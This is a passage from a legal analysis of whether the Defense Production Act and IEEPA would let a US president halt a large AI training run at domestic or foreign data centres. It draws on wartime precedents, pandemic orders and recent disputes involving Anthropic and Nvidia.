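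The regulation also requires Commerce to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, so that none gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order against a single developer would be hard to justify under that requirement, even if only that developer had a model of concern. A threshold that applied to all large training runs would be easier to defend. Each order must have start and end dates, so Commerce could not impose an open-ended ban, although it could issue another order when the first expired.

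A president could get around some of these limits. Commerce could amend its regulation. The law normally requires public notice and comment first, but agencies can sometimes skip that step in an emergency. The president might also act personally, since section 101(d) requires published standards only from agencies that exercise his delegated authority. But amending the regulation would not expand the powers granted by the statute. If a court decided that "allocate" did not cover stopping dangerous work, Commerce's example of a directive that stops production would not make the order valid.

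### Orders from the Korean War

Officials did use the act to stop some civilian production in its first years. The National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency set up in September 1950, restricted how much aluminum and copper manufacturers could put into civilian goods. It later banned copper from many products. From July 1951, under the Controlled Materials Plan, officials divided the country's steel, copper and aluminum among military and civilian programs. A manufacturer without an allotment of metal could be unable to make a product even if it had a factory, workers and customers.

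Of these orders, Order M-4, issued in October 1950, came closest to a halt. It prohibited builders from starting work on places of amusement, such as bowling alleys, dance halls, race tracks and swimming pools. M-4 banned an otherwise legal activity based on what the building was for, without requiring anyone to produce or deliver anything. A government lawyer would argue that the same power allows officials to forbid new training runs above a threshold today.

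But officials issued M-4 to save building materials for defense, not because they objected to bowling, and they would have had no reason for the order if steel had been plentiful. M-4 also stopped builders from starting new projects, whereas a president worried about a particular model would probably want to interrupt a training run already under way.

The Korean War orders also came from an earlier version of the act. In 1953, Congress kept the powers for defense production but generally ended their use to control the civilian market, except where shortages and defense demand would otherwise cause serious hardship. The findings in section 101(b) date from that change. The 1950 act already gave officials power to allocate materials and facilities, so M-4 still shows what they thought "allocate" meant, but it does not show that a modern president could impose similar controls without a shortage.

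An even stronger example is from the Second World War. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close because the country needed their miners and equipment to produce copper and other war metals. The board acted under a statute with nearly the same language as the Defense Production Act, which let the president allocate materials and facilities in such manner and on such conditions as he considered appropriate. The mines stayed shut until 1945, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government did not owe the owners compensation.

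The gold mines are a better match for a training run than bowling alleys are, because they were operating businesses that the government shut down completely. But the wartime statute let the president allocate only when defense needs would cause a shortage, and the board closed the mines to free scarce labor and machinery for other mines. Section 101(a) has no explicit shortage requirement. The government could argue that Congress left it out deliberately, while a company would say that the word "allocate" implies it.

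### Stopping a danger when nothing is scarce

The strongest objection to a halt order under the act is that it would not allocate a scarce resource. To allocate something ordinarily means to divide it among users or uses, and an order that takes computing power away from a developer and leaves the chips idle does not divide anything. Nor would the order depend on a shortage. The War Production Board would have reopened the gold mines if it had suddenly had enough miners, but a president who feared a model would still want to stop the training run even if chip supply doubled overnight.

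The Supreme Court's opinion in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944) supports the objection. Officials had barred a Washington fuel oil dealer from receiving oil for resale after it broke wartime rationing rules. The Court upheld the order because keeping scarce oil from a dealer who wasted it was a reasonable part of allocation. But it said the case would be quite different if officials had cut a dealer off for reasons unrelated to allocating the oil or distributing it efficiently. A developer could quote that passage against an order whose real purpose was to prevent a model from being created.

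The answer depends on the government's reasons as well as the wording of its order. If the armed forces urgently needed the Texas cluster and the developer refused to release it, an order to stop training and hand over the capacity would be close to the Korean War cases. If officials only wanted to end the training run, they would have to rely on the act's general phrases about conditions and national defense. A government with both motives could cite the military need in its written plan. A court might accept that reason, unless the president had just said publicly that the model was too dangerous to finish.

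Neither side has much recent practice to rely on. Rozenshtein reports Baker's finding that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker also describes its language as the kind that executive branch lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching". The main exception is the pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations used the act to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. In April 2020, FEMA also used the allocation power to bar exporters from sending certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval. This order prohibited private companies from acting, but it did so to keep scarce goods for American hospitals.

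Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims powers of great economic or political importance. Halting frontier training would probably qualify, given how much money and national policy now depend on it. Rozenshtein notes in the government's favor that Congress plainly did authorize some economic compulsion in this act. But he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products, and a ban on making a new product is far from that.

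Congress also let the original act's requisition power lapse, so the president can no longer use the act to take over a cluster and switch it off. A permanent halt ordered under the allocation power would affect the developer much as a seizure would, and a court might hesitate to read that power into the act's general wording after Congress let the specific power expire. A temporary order that applied to all developers and redirected the capacity would be easier to uphold. On balance, the act could support a halt that was part of a real effort to obtain computing power for defense, but it is a poor basis for one justified by danger alone.

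### The threat against Anthropic

The argument over what Title I lets the government do to an AI company gained practical importance in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract in which the Pentagon agreed not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

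Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply something, but the legal readings published that week also apply to an order to stop work. Rozenshtein distinguished two demands the Pentagon might make: to get the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or to have Anthropic retrain the model to remove its built-in limits. The first looked easier to justify. The government could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service, so the Pentagon was asking for a product it had never offered.

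Charlie Bullock, who had previously analyzed how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed that the question was open but thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government. He considered forced retraining much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the act does not clearly let the government demand one.

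A halt order would avoid that problem because it would not require the company to make or sell anything. But it would also give the government nothing to use, whereas Hegseth's demand would have served the act's ordinary purpose by giving the Pentagon a service it wanted. The reading most favorable to the government in the Anthropic dispute concerned the terms on which a company provides a service. It does not imply that the president can forbid the company to develop its next one.

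Rozenshtein also raised a First Amendment objection to forced retraining. If a developer's training choices are a form of expression, the government would be compelling the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training is expression. A developer ordered to stop training could adapt the argument by claiming that the order prevented it from speaking. The government would find it easier to defend a limit based on the amount of computation than one based on the content of the model's output.

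The dispute also shows how the act can work without a formal order. Bullock expected that a company would comply under protest, because disobedience carries criminal penalties, and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. That delay might matter little for a supply order, but a developer that paused a training run for even a few days would be giving the government part of what it wanted. If the threat were credible, the developer might agree to pause before anyone signed an order. Baker has observed that merely having a power can give the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation.

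The Pentagon's threat set no precedent for using Title I to order an AI company to do anything. The second Trump administration used the act for minerals and energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's August 2026 account.

### Leverage over Nvidia

Pentagon officials reportedly considered using the act again in November 2026, after Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI training. Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, weighed invoking it to press Nvidia's board to take Huang back, according to a Washington Post report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Hegseth, defense officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. A Pentagon official denied that either man had proposed this.

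The act does not let a president choose a company's executives, but an administration official told the Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects. The government could thus use its lawful power over production to pressure a company on a decision the act does not cover. A president could try the same with an AI developer by placing large rated orders for its computing capacity and offering to withdraw them if the developer paused a training run.

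That tactic would be easier to defend in court than an order to stop training, because the priority power is well established and each rated order would look ordinary. It would also be expensive, and the developer could challenge it by showing that the government had no use for what it was buying. The Jerusalem Post contrasts the reported plan with earlier uses of the Act, when presidents sought more ventilators, fire hoses or baby formula.

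### An act close to expiry

The act was also days from expiring in early December 2026. Congress has to renew most of it periodically. The previous renewal, part of the annual defense bill, lasted until September 30, 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*, 2025). A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 moved the date to December 11. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes only the date, not the president's powers.

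A further stopgap, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), was before the House on December 8, but Congress had not passed it. It would extend temporary government funding to March 19, 2027. Extending the funding date does not by itself renew the Defense Production Act, which has its own expiry date in section 717(a). Unless Congress changes that date, the general allocation power ends on December 11, and a president would have no Title I basis for the kind of halt order described above. The energy power in section 101(c) would survive because a 1975 law protects it from the act's expiry, but it would not help much against a training run.

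A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend the Defense Production Act for longer, to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026. As of mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

H.R. 7688 would also narrow Title I, which the president can now use whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let him use it only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster relief law), or a public health emergency. The findings about scarce materials would remain. Agencies would also have to consult the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body, about their standards for using the powers.

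A president who wanted to halt a training run could meet the new condition by declaring an emergency over advanced AI. This would require only his signature, but it would publicly commit him to an account of the danger. His lawyers might even welcome the new condition, since they could argue that it had made Title I a power to address any kind of emergency. The developer would answer that Congress had added a condition to the allocation power without changing the meaning of "allocate".

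## Does the Defense Production Act reach sites and subsidiaries abroad?

Even if a court accepted that the president could use the allocation power to stop a training run in Texas, the same order for a run in Narvik would have to pass the two-step test from *RJR Nabisco*. The government would probably lose at the first step, because section 101 gives no clear sign that it applies abroad. At the second step, the result could depend on whether the order controlled a building, the chips in it, or the work of engineers in California.

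### Persons, facilities and domestic sources

Section 101(a) does not mention location. The Defense Production Act of 1950 defines a "person" as an individual, corporation, partnership, association, other organized group, or state or local government. The definition does not mention foreign companies, but read literally, "corporation" could include a Norwegian company. That reading is too broad, because it would let the president order a Norwegian firm with no American business to fill Pentagon contracts before its own customers' orders. The Supreme Court also held in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum Co.* (2013) that general words such as "any" do not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality.

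The definition of "facilities" has the same weakness. It includes "all types of buildings" but doesn't specify where the buildings must be, so it doesn't settle whether a data center in Narvik is covered.

Congress paid more attention to geography when it defined a "domestic source" as a business that does substantially all of its work on a government contract for critical components or technology in the United States or Canada, and that buys its parts from businesses that do the same. The definition depends on where the work is done, regardless of who owns the company. An American AI company that fulfilled such a contract from Narvik would not qualify, while a Norwegian-owned company working in Texas could. Any business that is not a domestic source is a "foreign source". The "domestic industrial base" consists of domestic sources that supply defense needs or could reasonably be expected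 to.

Government lawyers could point out that section 101(a) uses none of these terms. Congress expressly limited some other powers to domestic matters, such as domestic energy supplies in section 101(c), so leaving "domestic" out of section 101(a) might mean that the general power is wider. This would be a decent argument if courts started from a neutral position, but under the presumption the government needs positive evidence of foreign reach, and the omission of a word doesn't provide it. The act's declaration of policy also favors the company, because it describes the president's powers as means to maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base.

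### Where the act mentions other countries

The Act's definition of national defense includes military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation. Its declaration of policy mentions foreign threats, and actions outside the United States that could reduce supplies of strategic materials. Section 303(b) lets the president pay more than the market price when necessary to secure overseas supplies.

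None of these passages lets the president give orders abroad. If the Pentagon wants air-defense parts for an ally, it can order a factory in Ohio to make them first, because the factory is in the United States. The government can't order a foreign mine to supply cobalt, but it can offer a better price. Similarly, the danger from a model trained in Norway might give the president a reason to use the act without letting him give orders in Norway.

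Congress has been cautious even about funding companies abroad. Under Title III, the act's financing title, businesses working in Australia or the United Kingdom can also count as domestic sources, but only for certain defense needs that businesses working in the United States or Canada cannot fully meet. Officials must also report to Congress at least 30 days before acting. It would be odd if Congress had set these conditions on subsidies in two close allies while silently letting the president command companies everywhere.

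A recent law shows how Congress writes when it wants to cover foreign companies. Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the outbound investment statute of December 2025 as an amendment to the Defense Production Act itself. The statute lets the Treasury restrict US persons "including their controlled foreign entities", as *Outbound Investment* (2025), a post on DealLawyers.com, summarizes it. Section 101 has no such phrase, and wording in another provision cannot extend its reach abroad, because courts apply the presumption against extraterritoriality to each provision separately.

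The enforcement provisions also fit a domestic law better than one that applies abroad. Under section 706, the president can ask a federal court for an injunction, and prosecutors can bring a criminal case in any district where part of the violation occurred. The section does not address violations that happen entirely abroad, but this is not decisive, because a separate federal statute determines where crimes committed outside every district are tried. The lack of any provision on conflicting foreign law is stronger evidence, because the Supreme Court counted the same omission against the employee in *Aramco*.

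Under Section 707, anyone who obeys an order is not liable for damages or penalties for doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid. An American court would have to honor that protection, but a Norwegian court would not, so a data center in Norway that obeyed a US order could still have to compensate a customer for lost computing time.

### A building in Norway or work in California

If section 101 does not clearly apply abroad, the government has to show that its order is a domestic use of the allocation power. An order barring the use of a data center in Narvik would probably fail this test even if Commerce sent it to a headquarters in California, because it would control the use of a building in Norway. Describing the order as a control on the data center's chips, which count as materials, would not help, since the chips are in Norway too.

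The government would do better to rely on its power over services. Commerce could forbid companies to use engineering work done in the United States to launch, supervise or repair any training run above 10^27 operations, wherever the chips are. The order would then regulate conduct in the United States, like the patent law in *WesternGeco*, which controlled what a company supplied from the country.

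The company could reply that Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power, which suggests that Congress did not want presidents to direct people's labor. This is a fair point, but the exclusion appears only in the priority clause, and Commerce would be regulating what the company did with its engineers' work, not making anyone take or leave a job. The government's bigger problem, which it also faces in Texas, is that a court could agree that the order was domestic and still reject it because officials were not allocating the engineers' services to anything.

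The act can also affect foreign sites by letting the government restrict exports, as FEMA did with masks in 2020. A similar order could stop a company from sending chips in a Texas warehouse to a site in Norway. That might delay a new cluster, but it would not stop one already running. It also would not cover chips shipped to the site directly from factories in Asia.

### Masks from 3M's foreign plants

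Another pandemic order came closer to a company's foreign operations. In a memorandum on April 2, 2020, President Trump directed FEMA to use whatever authority the Defense Production Act provided to acquire N95 respirators from any appropriate subsidiary or affiliate of 3M. 3M, a Minnesota company, made the respirators in the United States, China, Singapore and elsewhere, and the memorandum did not exclude its foreign subsidiaries.

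The next day, 3M announced that the administration had asked it to import more respirators from its overseas operations, and that China had recently approved the export of 10 million. On April 6, the company and the administration agreed on a plan to import 166.5 million over three months, mainly from 3M's factory in China.

The memorandum only told officials to use the authority they had, and did not establish that this authority extended to China. No court had to decide the question because 3M agreed to cooperate. A government lawyer could still cite the episode as a case in which a president used the act to obtain goods from foreign subsidiaries. The plan also depended on China's permission. With a halt order, a parent company might be able to stop a training run over a network without moving anything across a border, but the host government could still object.

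### Commerce's reading of the priority power

The executive branch has usually taken a narrow view of its power abroad. The Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules under which agencies and contractors place rated orders. Commerce acknowledges in the section on foreign suppliers that priority ratings "have no legal authority outside of the United States" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Military assistance programs with other nations and international organizations*, 2025).

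An American contractor that urgently needs a part from a Swedish factory cannot use a priority rating to make the factory fill its order first. It has to ask the Pentagon office responsible for Title I, which can seek what the regulation calls informal assistance in Sweden. But when a Swedish company needs an American part, Commerce can authorize a rating that binds the American supplier if the Swedish government sponsors the request and the Pentagon endorses it.

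The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) already contained the same statement about ratings. Commerce kept the statement when it amended the section in July 2024 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

The government could argue that the statement covers only priority ratings, while a halt order would use the allocation power. But Congress granted both powers in the same sentence and did not give either one a wider territorial reach. It would be strange if the president could shut a Norwegian factory but could not make it fill a Pentagon order first. Commerce could delete the statement, but a late change of position would probably carry little weight, as the EEOC's did in *Aramco*.

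### Requests to allied suppliers

To get priority for its orders from foreign suppliers, the Pentagon relies on Security of Supply Arrangements with allied governments. The Congressional Research Service describes them as non-binding international agreements that let the Pentagon request priority from companies in the partner country and the partner request the same from American companies. The Department of Defense's *DoD, Denmark MOD Sign Security of Supply Arrangement* (2023) also calls the arrangement with Denmark non-binding.

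The arrangement with South Korea binds American suppliers more strongly than Korean ones. Defense and Munitions reports that Washington supports Korean orders through its own priorities system, which American suppliers must obey. In return, South Korea sets up a code of conduct under which its companies "voluntarily agree to make every reasonable effort" to give American orders priority. A Korean company that breaks this promise does not violate the Defense Production Act.

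As of May 2025, the regulation listed 16 partners: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Canada, which the Department of Defense also counts as a partner, has its own section in the rules. India signed an arrangement in August 2024 but was not yet listed. Because Norway was listed, a channel exists for requests about Narvik. Portugal, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not listed.

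These arrangements suggest that the Pentagon does not think it can compel foreign suppliers, since it would have less need to negotiate for their cooperation if it could. This inference is stronger for a foreign company that rents out chips than for an American company's foreign branch. It is also not conclusive, because allies sometimes request cooperation that they have the power to compel.

The Pentagon could try to use an arrangement to displace a training run by asking a Norwegian operator to give a defense order priority on a cluster where an American company was training a model. But the Pentagon would need a real order, and the operator could refuse. If the operator agreed, its existing customer might sue for breach of contract. Because the arrangements exist to speed up deliveries, a request only to leave the chips idle would fall outside their purpose.

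### The duty to report AI training

The federal government has invoked the act for AI training once, to collect information. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to use the act to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training activities, their security measures, who held the model's parameters, and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

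Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and clusters that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or were acquiring or developing a large computing cluster. The bureau would then have sent them detailed questions.

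The proposed duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law (including their foreign branches), and individuals in the United States. The definition left out foreign subsidiaries, although the bureau could have included companies that US persons control.

The definition of a reportable training run did not depend on where the chips were, so a Delaware company would have had to report a large run at its own branch in Norway, or one that its engineers launched from California on rented Norwegian chips. A Norwegian subsidiary that conducted the run with its own staff and chips would not have had to report it, though the parent might have had to if its own engineers took part. It is less clear whether a parent would have come into "possession" of a cluster, in the proposed rule's terms, when its subsidiary bought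 one.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. No court ruled on whether the act allowed the reporting duty or could cover activity abroad.

### Why reporting is different from stopping

The proposed rule relied on section 705, which lets the president demand information, records and testimony from any person to administer the act or to study the capabilities of the American industrial base. A company can answer such a demand from its headquarters by describing its work in Norway, without stopping the training there. Under the focus test, the regulated conduct would be giving information to the US government, which the company does in the United States. A halt order under section 101 would instead regulate the training itself, which takes place in Norway.

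The two duties also affect the host country differently. Norway might object if American officials demanded records that Norwegian law protects, but filing a routine report would not shut down any machine there. In that respect, a reporting duty resembles the order to testify in *Blackmer*.

Section 705 lets officials inspect premises and property, but they need Norway's consent to do so in Narvik. If a company refuses to answer a subpoena, the government can go to a federal court in any district where the company is found, resides or transacts business. The court can order the company to testify or produce documents, but section 705 does not let it stop the activity that the documents describe.

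A reporting duty could still make a later halt order much more effective. Officials would learn about a training run up to six months before it began, and could then find out who controlled the job, where the chips were, and which law might apply. The power to demand information, in section 705, may also outlast the power to allocate, because the section's wording keeps it in force for two years after the act expires. A company could dispute this, because the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions as exempt from expiry, and section 705 is not one of them.

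### What the act could do in each of the four cases

In case 1, where an American company runs the site as a foreign branch, the company is clearly a person under the act, and a court can punish it if it disobeys a valid order. An order to close the data center would still probably fail, because the facility is abroad. Commerce could try to cut off services that the company's American staff provide to the site. The Pentagon could also place large rated orders for the company's computing capacity in Texas, but that might give the company a reason to move more training to Norway.

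The act is weaker in case 2, where a wholly owned subsidiary runs the site. Section 101 has no rule that treats a foreign subsidiary's conduct as its parent's. Commerce could try to stop the parent from sending engineering help, software updates or chips from the United States. But if the subsidiary already had the training code and a recent checkpoint, its own technicians could continue the training without them.

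In case 3, where the American company holds 30 percent of a joint venture, a limit on American services would affect the venture only if it depended on those services. The foreign partner and its staff would have no duty to obey. At a site in Norway, the Pentagon could ask the venture to give a defense order priority, but could not require it to.

Case 4, where the American company rents the machines, gives the government its best chance. Engineers in California control the training run, so an order limiting their services would regulate work done in the United States and could end the run without involving the machines' foreign owner. The order would still have to qualify as an allocation, as it would if the machines were in Texas. If the company moved control of the run to London, the government would have to argue, under the first step of the test, that section 101 covers services performed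 abroad.

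## Does IEEPA let the president prohibit a training run?

IEEPA suits a halt order abroad better than the Defense Production Act does, because it expressly lets the president issue prohibitions and covers foreign property. Government lawyers wouldn't have to argue that stopping work is a form of allocation, as they would under the Defense Production Act. But they would have to justify applying a statute that Congress wrote for threats from other countries to a threat created by an American company.

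Under section 202 of the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977; 50 U.S.C. 1701), the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Section 203 (50 U.S.C. 1702) then lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit many kinds of dealings with property. A foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property, and either the property or the person dealing with it must be subject to US jurisdiction.

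### Declaring the emergency

A president can easily declare an emergency under IEEPA. Since 1990, presidents have declared about 1.5 new emergencies a year under the law and issued about 4.5 executive orders a year citing it, according to Justice Gorsuch in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the February 2026 U.S. Supreme Court decision that ended President Trump's emergency tariffs. The first emergency, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force after more than four decades.

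Section 202 requires a new emergency declaration for each new threat, so a president could not reuse an old one. He must consult Congress "in every possible instance" and immediately send it a report explaining why the threat is extraordinary and has a foreign source. He must also name in the report any foreign countries with respect to which he is acting, and explain why. For a run at Narvik, he would probably have to name Norway, a NATO ally.

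### Can an American company create a foreign threat?

The statute does not define "source". Government lawyers could read the word geographically, since section 202 refers to where a threat comes from and does not mention the nationality of whoever creates it. A model trained in Abu Dhabi is created on chips there, and any theft of the model or escape from its operators' control would start there.

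The company would answer that the design, data and code came from San Francisco, and that the model would be just as dangerous if the chips were in Texas. This is a good answer if the president's only concern is what the model can do. The chips' location then adds nothing to the danger, so it is hard to call it the source.

The government would do better to identify a risk that depends on the foreign site. The host government might seize a checkpoint, local staff might copy the model's parameters, or another country might attack the building. Only a "substantial part" of the threat has to come from abroad, so the president could admit that some of it originates in the United States.

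Export controls are a useful precedent. When the Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency over foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology. The products were American, so the foreign element was who might get them. The government ran its main export control system under that emergency until Congress passed a new statute in 2018.

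But relying on foreign access would limit what the president could order. Section 202 lets him use IEEPA's powers only to deal with the threat he has declared. If he declared an emergency over theft from foreign data centers, the company could offer better security or move the run to Texas, and would have a strong case that this solved the problem. The Court of International Trade enforced the same condition in 2025, when it ruled that tariffs meant to pressure other governments did not "deal with" drug trafficking. The Supreme Court later decided the tariff cases on a different ground.

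### Prohibiting the use of chips

Training a model is a use of chips, and section 203 lists "use" among the dealings a president may prohibit. Justice Kagan counted nine verbs and 11 objects in the provision, which combine into 99 actions a president can take, including prohibiting the use of foreign property.

IEEPA also lets the president act through licenses, so he could issue a broad ban and exempt whatever he wanted to continue. For example, an order might forbid American companies to use foreign-owned computing capacity for any training run above 10^27 operations, while licensing inference and smaller runs. The Treasury or Commerce Department could then grant individual licenses to developers that met security conditions.

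Another clause covers bank transfers in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could use it to stop an AI company from paying its foreign landlord. This would end a run more slowly, because the landlord might go weeks without rent before cutting off the machines.

The president could not take ownership of the cluster. IEEPA lets him confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, and only if the property belongs to foreigners he determines were involved.

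### Who has an interest in the property?

The property condition is easy to meet when an American company rents machines abroad, because any foreign company that owns the machines has an interest in them. At Narvik, for example, a British company, Nscale, is installing the chips that Microsoft will use.

A wholly owned subsidiary is a little harder. Sanctions rules have generally treated a company as a national of the country where it is incorporated, so a Norwegian subsidiary's chips would be foreign property. The American parent could object that it owns all the shares, which leaves no real foreign stake. It could cite *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. The charity held legal title, but the court looked at who stood to benefit from the assets and found a foreign interest. By that test,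 a subsidiary whose profits all go to its American parent looks American. The government would reply that the statute covers "any interest", which ought to include legal ownership.

The condition is hardest to meet at a foreign branch, where the American company owns both the building and the chips. A local bank might hold a mortgage on the site, or a foreign investor might have a claim on the machines. If neither does, the government might have to rely on the electricity supplier. A supplier normally has no claim on its customer's chips, but it has an interest in its power contract with the customer. The president could prohibit the company from buying electricity under that contract for a training run.

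This argument has some support in the Treasury's sanctions rules, which define property to include contracts and services, and an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". But almost every large American business buys something from a foreign supplier, so if any foreign contract were enough, IEEPA would reach most of the economy. A judge would probably want a closer connection between the foreign interest and the activity the president banned.

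### A person or property under US jurisdiction

IEEPA requires jurisdiction over either the person or the property, so it can apply to a Delaware company using chips in Norway. Its wording gives the government a much better case at the first step of the *RJR Nabisco* test than the Defense Production Act's does. A statute about threats from abroad and Americans' dealings in foreign property would do little if it applied only inside the United States. It is harder to say whether the wording also covers a foreign subsidiary.

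Even if the first step failed, the government could argue that an engineer in California who launches a job on rented chips is using them from California, because IEEPA regulates what people do with property as well as the property itself.

The government can most easily meet both the property and jurisdiction conditions when an American company rents chips from a foreign one, as in case 4, because the chips are foreign property and the company using them is American. In case 1, the president can easily command the company, but the only foreign interest may be in an electricity contract. In case 2, the chips probably count as foreign property, but the subsidiary that operates them may be outside US jurisdiction. In case 3, the president could forbid the American shareholder to supply money, staff or code, but the joint venture might be able to continue without them.

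### The same run in Texas

If the company trained the model in its own data center in Texas, the government would have trouble showing either that the threat had a foreign source or that the run involved foreign property. The developer, the chips and the engineers would all be in the United States. A foreign government might want to steal the model, but that is true of many American products. The government could point out that a factory in Taiwan made the chips, but a manufacturer normally gives up its ownership when it sells them.

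The majority in *Learning Resources* described IEEPA's verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company that rents chips in Norway is engaged in foreign commerce, but one that trains on its own machines in Texas is not, at least for that run.

IEEPA could therefore let a president stop a training run in Norway but not an identical one in Texas. A company ordered to halt a run at Narvik could load the latest checkpoint onto chips in the United States and continue training. To prevent that, the president would have to block the checkpoint from entering the country, which might conflict with the statute's exemption for information.

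### Cloud customers

Presidents have already used IEEPA to regulate computing. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to hide where their attacks came from. Trump directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. He also let the department prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in certain countries.

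President Biden extended this approach to AI in Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that also used the Defense Production Act to require reports. American cloud companies would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that combined this duty with the one from the 2021 order. Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later, before Commerce had finalized the rule, but left the 2021 order in place.

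The proposed rule treated a training run as something IEEPA could cover, but only when the customer was foreign. An American developer renting from an American cloud company would have had nothing to report, but its Norwegian subsidiary would have counted as a foreign customer. If the subsidiary rented American-owned chips, Commerce's power to restrict accounts would nearly amount to a power to halt its training, provided officials could connect the account to foreign cyberattacks.

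### The bulk-power order

A more recent order shows how a president might use IEEPA to control machines that are already running. On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid (*Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). The order is Executive Order 14421 in the Federal Register, though Baker McKenzie (2026) gives the number as 14420. The firm says it significantly expands a 2020 order that led the Energy Department to prohibit some equipment.

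The order finds that the foreign supply of such equipment is an extraordinary threat, partly because the equipment might contain hidden means of remote access. It bans new purchases and installations when the energy secretary determines that a hostile supplier is involved and that the deal poses an undue risk. The foreign interest can be an interest in the supply contract, so the order relies on the same broad reading of property that the government would need at a foreign branch.

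The order also covers equipment that utilities installed before August 26, which is "not fully grandfathered" (Pillsbury, 2026). After making the required findings, the secretary can set conditions on its continued use, including a requirement to disconnect or remove it. Before ordering a disconnection, he must consider reliability, safety, and whether secure replacements are available.

An order on AI training could follow the same design. It might declare an emergency over the security of foreign computing sites and let the commerce secretary decide which sites posed an undue risk and set conditions on American companies' continued use of them. One condition could be that companies suspend large training runs. The secretary would have to consider the effect on hospitals and ministries that depended on the same machines.

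The bulk-power order is a better model for the form of a halt order than for its legal basis. It controls equipment in the United States made by foreign companies, and the danger is what a foreign government might do with that equipment. At Narvik, the equipment would be in Norway and the danger would come from an American customer. The precedent would fit better at a site whose owner had close ties to a rival power, because the president could make a similar finding about that owner.

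### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the president "directly or indirectly" regulate or prohibit the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 for items such as publications, films, photographs and tapes. In 1994, it extended the exemption to "any information", regardless of format or means of transmission, and added CD-ROMs and news wire feeds to the examples.

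Read literally, this covers a model's weights, which make up most of its parameters. An engineer can send them as a file from Narvik to California. The training code sent the other way is also information. A developer would therefore argue that an order to halt training abroad indirectly prohibits importing the finished model.

Courts considered the word "indirectly" in 2020, when President Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. His August 6 order relied on a 2019 emergency over foreign communications technology, and the Commerce Department then listed five kinds of business dealings with TikTok that it would prohibit. A judge in California halted a similar ban on the messaging app WeChat because of serious First Amendment concerns.

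In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the first TikTok prohibition on September 27, 2020. The government had aimed the ban at business transactions, but Law Street Media's *Here We Go Again* reports that TikTok argued the restrictions amounted at least to "indirect regulation" of its users' material. Nichols found that the restrictions probably exceeded IEEPA. According to Lawfare, he also relied on the statute's exemption for personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

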